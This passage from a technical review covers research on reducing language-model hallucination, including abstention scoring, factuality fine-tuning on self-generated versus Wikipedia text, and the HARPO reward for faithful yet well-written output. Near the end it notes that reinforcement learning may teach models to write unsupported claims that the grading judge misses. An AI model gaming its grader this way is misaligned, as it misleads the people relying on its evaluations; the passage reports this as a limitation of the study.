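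AA-Omniscience doesn't distinguish fabricated answers from repeated falsehoods. A wrong answer also doesn't always mean that the model lacked the fact. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two scientists, added a fact that ruled one of them out, and asked models to choose. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Training a model to abstain when it lacks a fact may do little to prevent such errors.

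Leaderboards have started to reward abstention. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. If the hallucination score is 100% minus the hallucination rate, the model that knew 60 answers and abstained on the rest would earn 11 of these 15 points, while the model that guessed would earn 6.4. But another 10% of the index comes from a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, and Kalai and colleagues list the original among the tests that give no credit for abstaining.

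### Fine-tuning on accurate text

Developers also fine-tune assistants on examples of good answers. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared two sources of such examples: human-written Wikipedia text and text that each model had written itself. It tested three assistants with about 7 billion parameters each (Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2) on biographies, the plots of books and films, and medical terms.

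The researchers had each model write ten answers about each person, plot or term, and split the answers into separate claims. To remove doubtful claims, they either had another program check each claim against the Wikipedia article or used a probe of the model's internal state, which they treat as a measure of what the model believes. They joined the remaining claims into a new text. If no claims remained, they used a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about [person]." To make the comparison fair, they kept the number of claims per training example the same for every method.

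After fine-tuning, the models wrote about people who were not in the training examples. The figures are the percentage of the models' claims that each person's Wikipedia article supported.

| Fine-tuning text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Model's own text, claims chosen at random | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Model's own text, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
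| Model's own text, checked by the probe | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

The Wikipedia text was the most accurate of the four kinds, but two of the three models gave their least accurate answers after training on it. The text selected by the probe contained more errors than the text checked against Wikipedia, but it led to more accurate answers. This result is more convincing because the program that checked claims against Wikipedia also judged the final answers, which should have favoured the models trained on the text it had selected.

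Much of the improvement came from writing less. Mistral's biographies shrank from an average of 63 claims to between 10 and 13, and the model declined to answer more than a quarter of the time. Even randomly chosen claims from its own answers helped it almost as much as Wikipedia did. But the choice of claims also mattered, because the probe's selections did far better than random ones in texts of about the same length.

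Fine-tuning on accurate human summaries lowered the share of supported claims about plots from 47.4% to 25.8% for Llama 2 and from 28.7% to 21.4% for Gemma, but raised it for Mistral.

Earlier research suggests a reason. In 2024 work cited by *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Gekhman and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on correct but unfamiliar facts can make its later answers less accurate. Suppose a fine-tuning example gives Ellen Marsh's correct birthplace, which the model never learned in pretraining. The model can reduce its penalty by memorising this fact or by becoming more likely to name a birthplace for anyone, including people it knows nothing about. The model's own text contains few unfamiliar facts, and the probe removes many of the model's guesses, so fine-tuning on what remains mostly trains the model to state things it already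 knows.

The length of training may matter too. According to Kalai and colleagues, Gekhman's team found that fine-tuning on new information can lower hallucination at first and raise it later. The researchers in the 2025 experiment had one Wikipedia text per subject and ten generated ones, so they trained on the Wikipedia text for ten times as many steps. Overtraining may therefore explain some of the Wikipedia text's poor results.

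So accurate sources are not enough in post-training either. Continued training on Wikipedia did not change error rates in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and in post-training, whether a text fits what the model already knows matters at least as much as whether it is accurate. The probe still depends on reliable sources, because the researchers had to train it on claims they had checked against Wikipedia. Those claims covered about 150 to 250 people, plots or terms for each subject.

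Developers could also reward accuracy during pretraining. The model would write its own continuation of a document instead of predicting the existing document's next token. A judge would check the claims in the continuation, and training would make well-supported continuations more likely. A continuation that left out Marsh's birthplace would score higher than one that included a guess. This method would deliberately give up some calibration to reduce fabrication.

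Such a method would depend heavily on the judge. A language model used as the judge may lack the same rare facts as the model being trained, so it would often need the source document. The judge would also have to recognise fiction, because treating a novelist's inventions as false claims would train the model not to write stories.

### Can one model be both inventive and accurate?

Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), who work for a fiction company, argue in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* that assistants write dull fiction because post-training teaches them to be truthful and direct. A novel needs invented events, characters who lie, and narrators who mislead the reader. They therefore started from a base model, Ministral 3 14B, and fine-tuned it on about 6,000 public-domain books, each paired with a plan that a language model had derived from the text. They report that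 the resulting model wrote better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

After this training, the model could still solve about half of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, although the books were unrelated to mathematics. When asked for historical fiction, it sometimes inserted real people whom the story didn't need. The usual worry is the reverse, that fiction will appear in factual answers. Zierstek and colleagues suspect that the base model had seen assistant-style examples before they received it. Neither result shows whether the model became more likely to invent facts when asked a factual question.

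*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities in the same models. It used reinforcement learning with a judge that marked any part of an answer the supplied source did not support and compared the quality of the writing with a reference answer. "Hallucination" here therefore means making a claim that a document in the prompt, such as an article to be summarised, does not support, rather than inventing something from memory.

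A simple way to combine the two rewards is to average them, but then good style can make up for false claims. Suppose the writing score runs from 0 to 1, and a text with no unsupported claims gets 1 for faithfulness. A beautifully written summary in which a tenth of the text is unsupported gets −0.1 for faithfulness and 1 for writing, an average of 0.45. A dull but faithful summary gets 0.5, which is hardly better. HARPO gives the writing reward only if the judge finds nothing unsupported:

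reward = faithfulness + writing, if nothing is unsupported

reward = −(share of text that is unsupported), otherwise

The beautiful summary now gets −0.1 and the dull one gets 1. HARPO also reduces the share of creative writing in the training examples from 95% at the start to 5% at the end. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of answers with unsupported content, so lower is better there, while higher is better in the other two.

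| Reward | Unsupported, summaries | Unsupported, questions | Creative writing | Other hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.3 | 3.3 | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.7 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Writing only | 24.3 | 2.7 | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of the two | 3.7 | 0.9 | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| HARPO | 1.1 | 1.0 | 27.5 | 12.4 |

Rewarding the model only for its writing more than tripled the rate of unsupported summaries. This is some of the most direct evidence that training for creativity can increase invention, but the cause was a reward for style, not fiction in the training data. The answers also grew longer during this training, which gave the model more chances to invent something. On questions about supplied documents, the rate of unsupported answers fell slightly.

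HARPO improved both creative writing and the faithfulness of summaries compared with the original model in all five models tested, which had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Training for only one of these abilities still produced the best results in that ability.

The order of training had a large effect on how often the model invented content. When Yu and colleagues reversed HARPO's order so that training ended with creative writing, 9.6% of summaries contained unsupported content. That was nearly nine times the rate with the original order, and higher than before any of this training. The creative-writing score rose to 34.3. Both versions used the same base model, rewards and collections of examples.

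The reported rates are probably too low, because the same judge gave the rewards and graded the results. On a separate test with human labels, it caught only about 61% of the summaries that contained unsupported claims, and reinforcement learning may have taught the models to write unsupported claims that the judge misses. Yu and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. A model that summarises an article is given the facts, and HARPO did not test whether the same rewards would stop it from inventing a birthplace for Ellen Marsh when no source is available.
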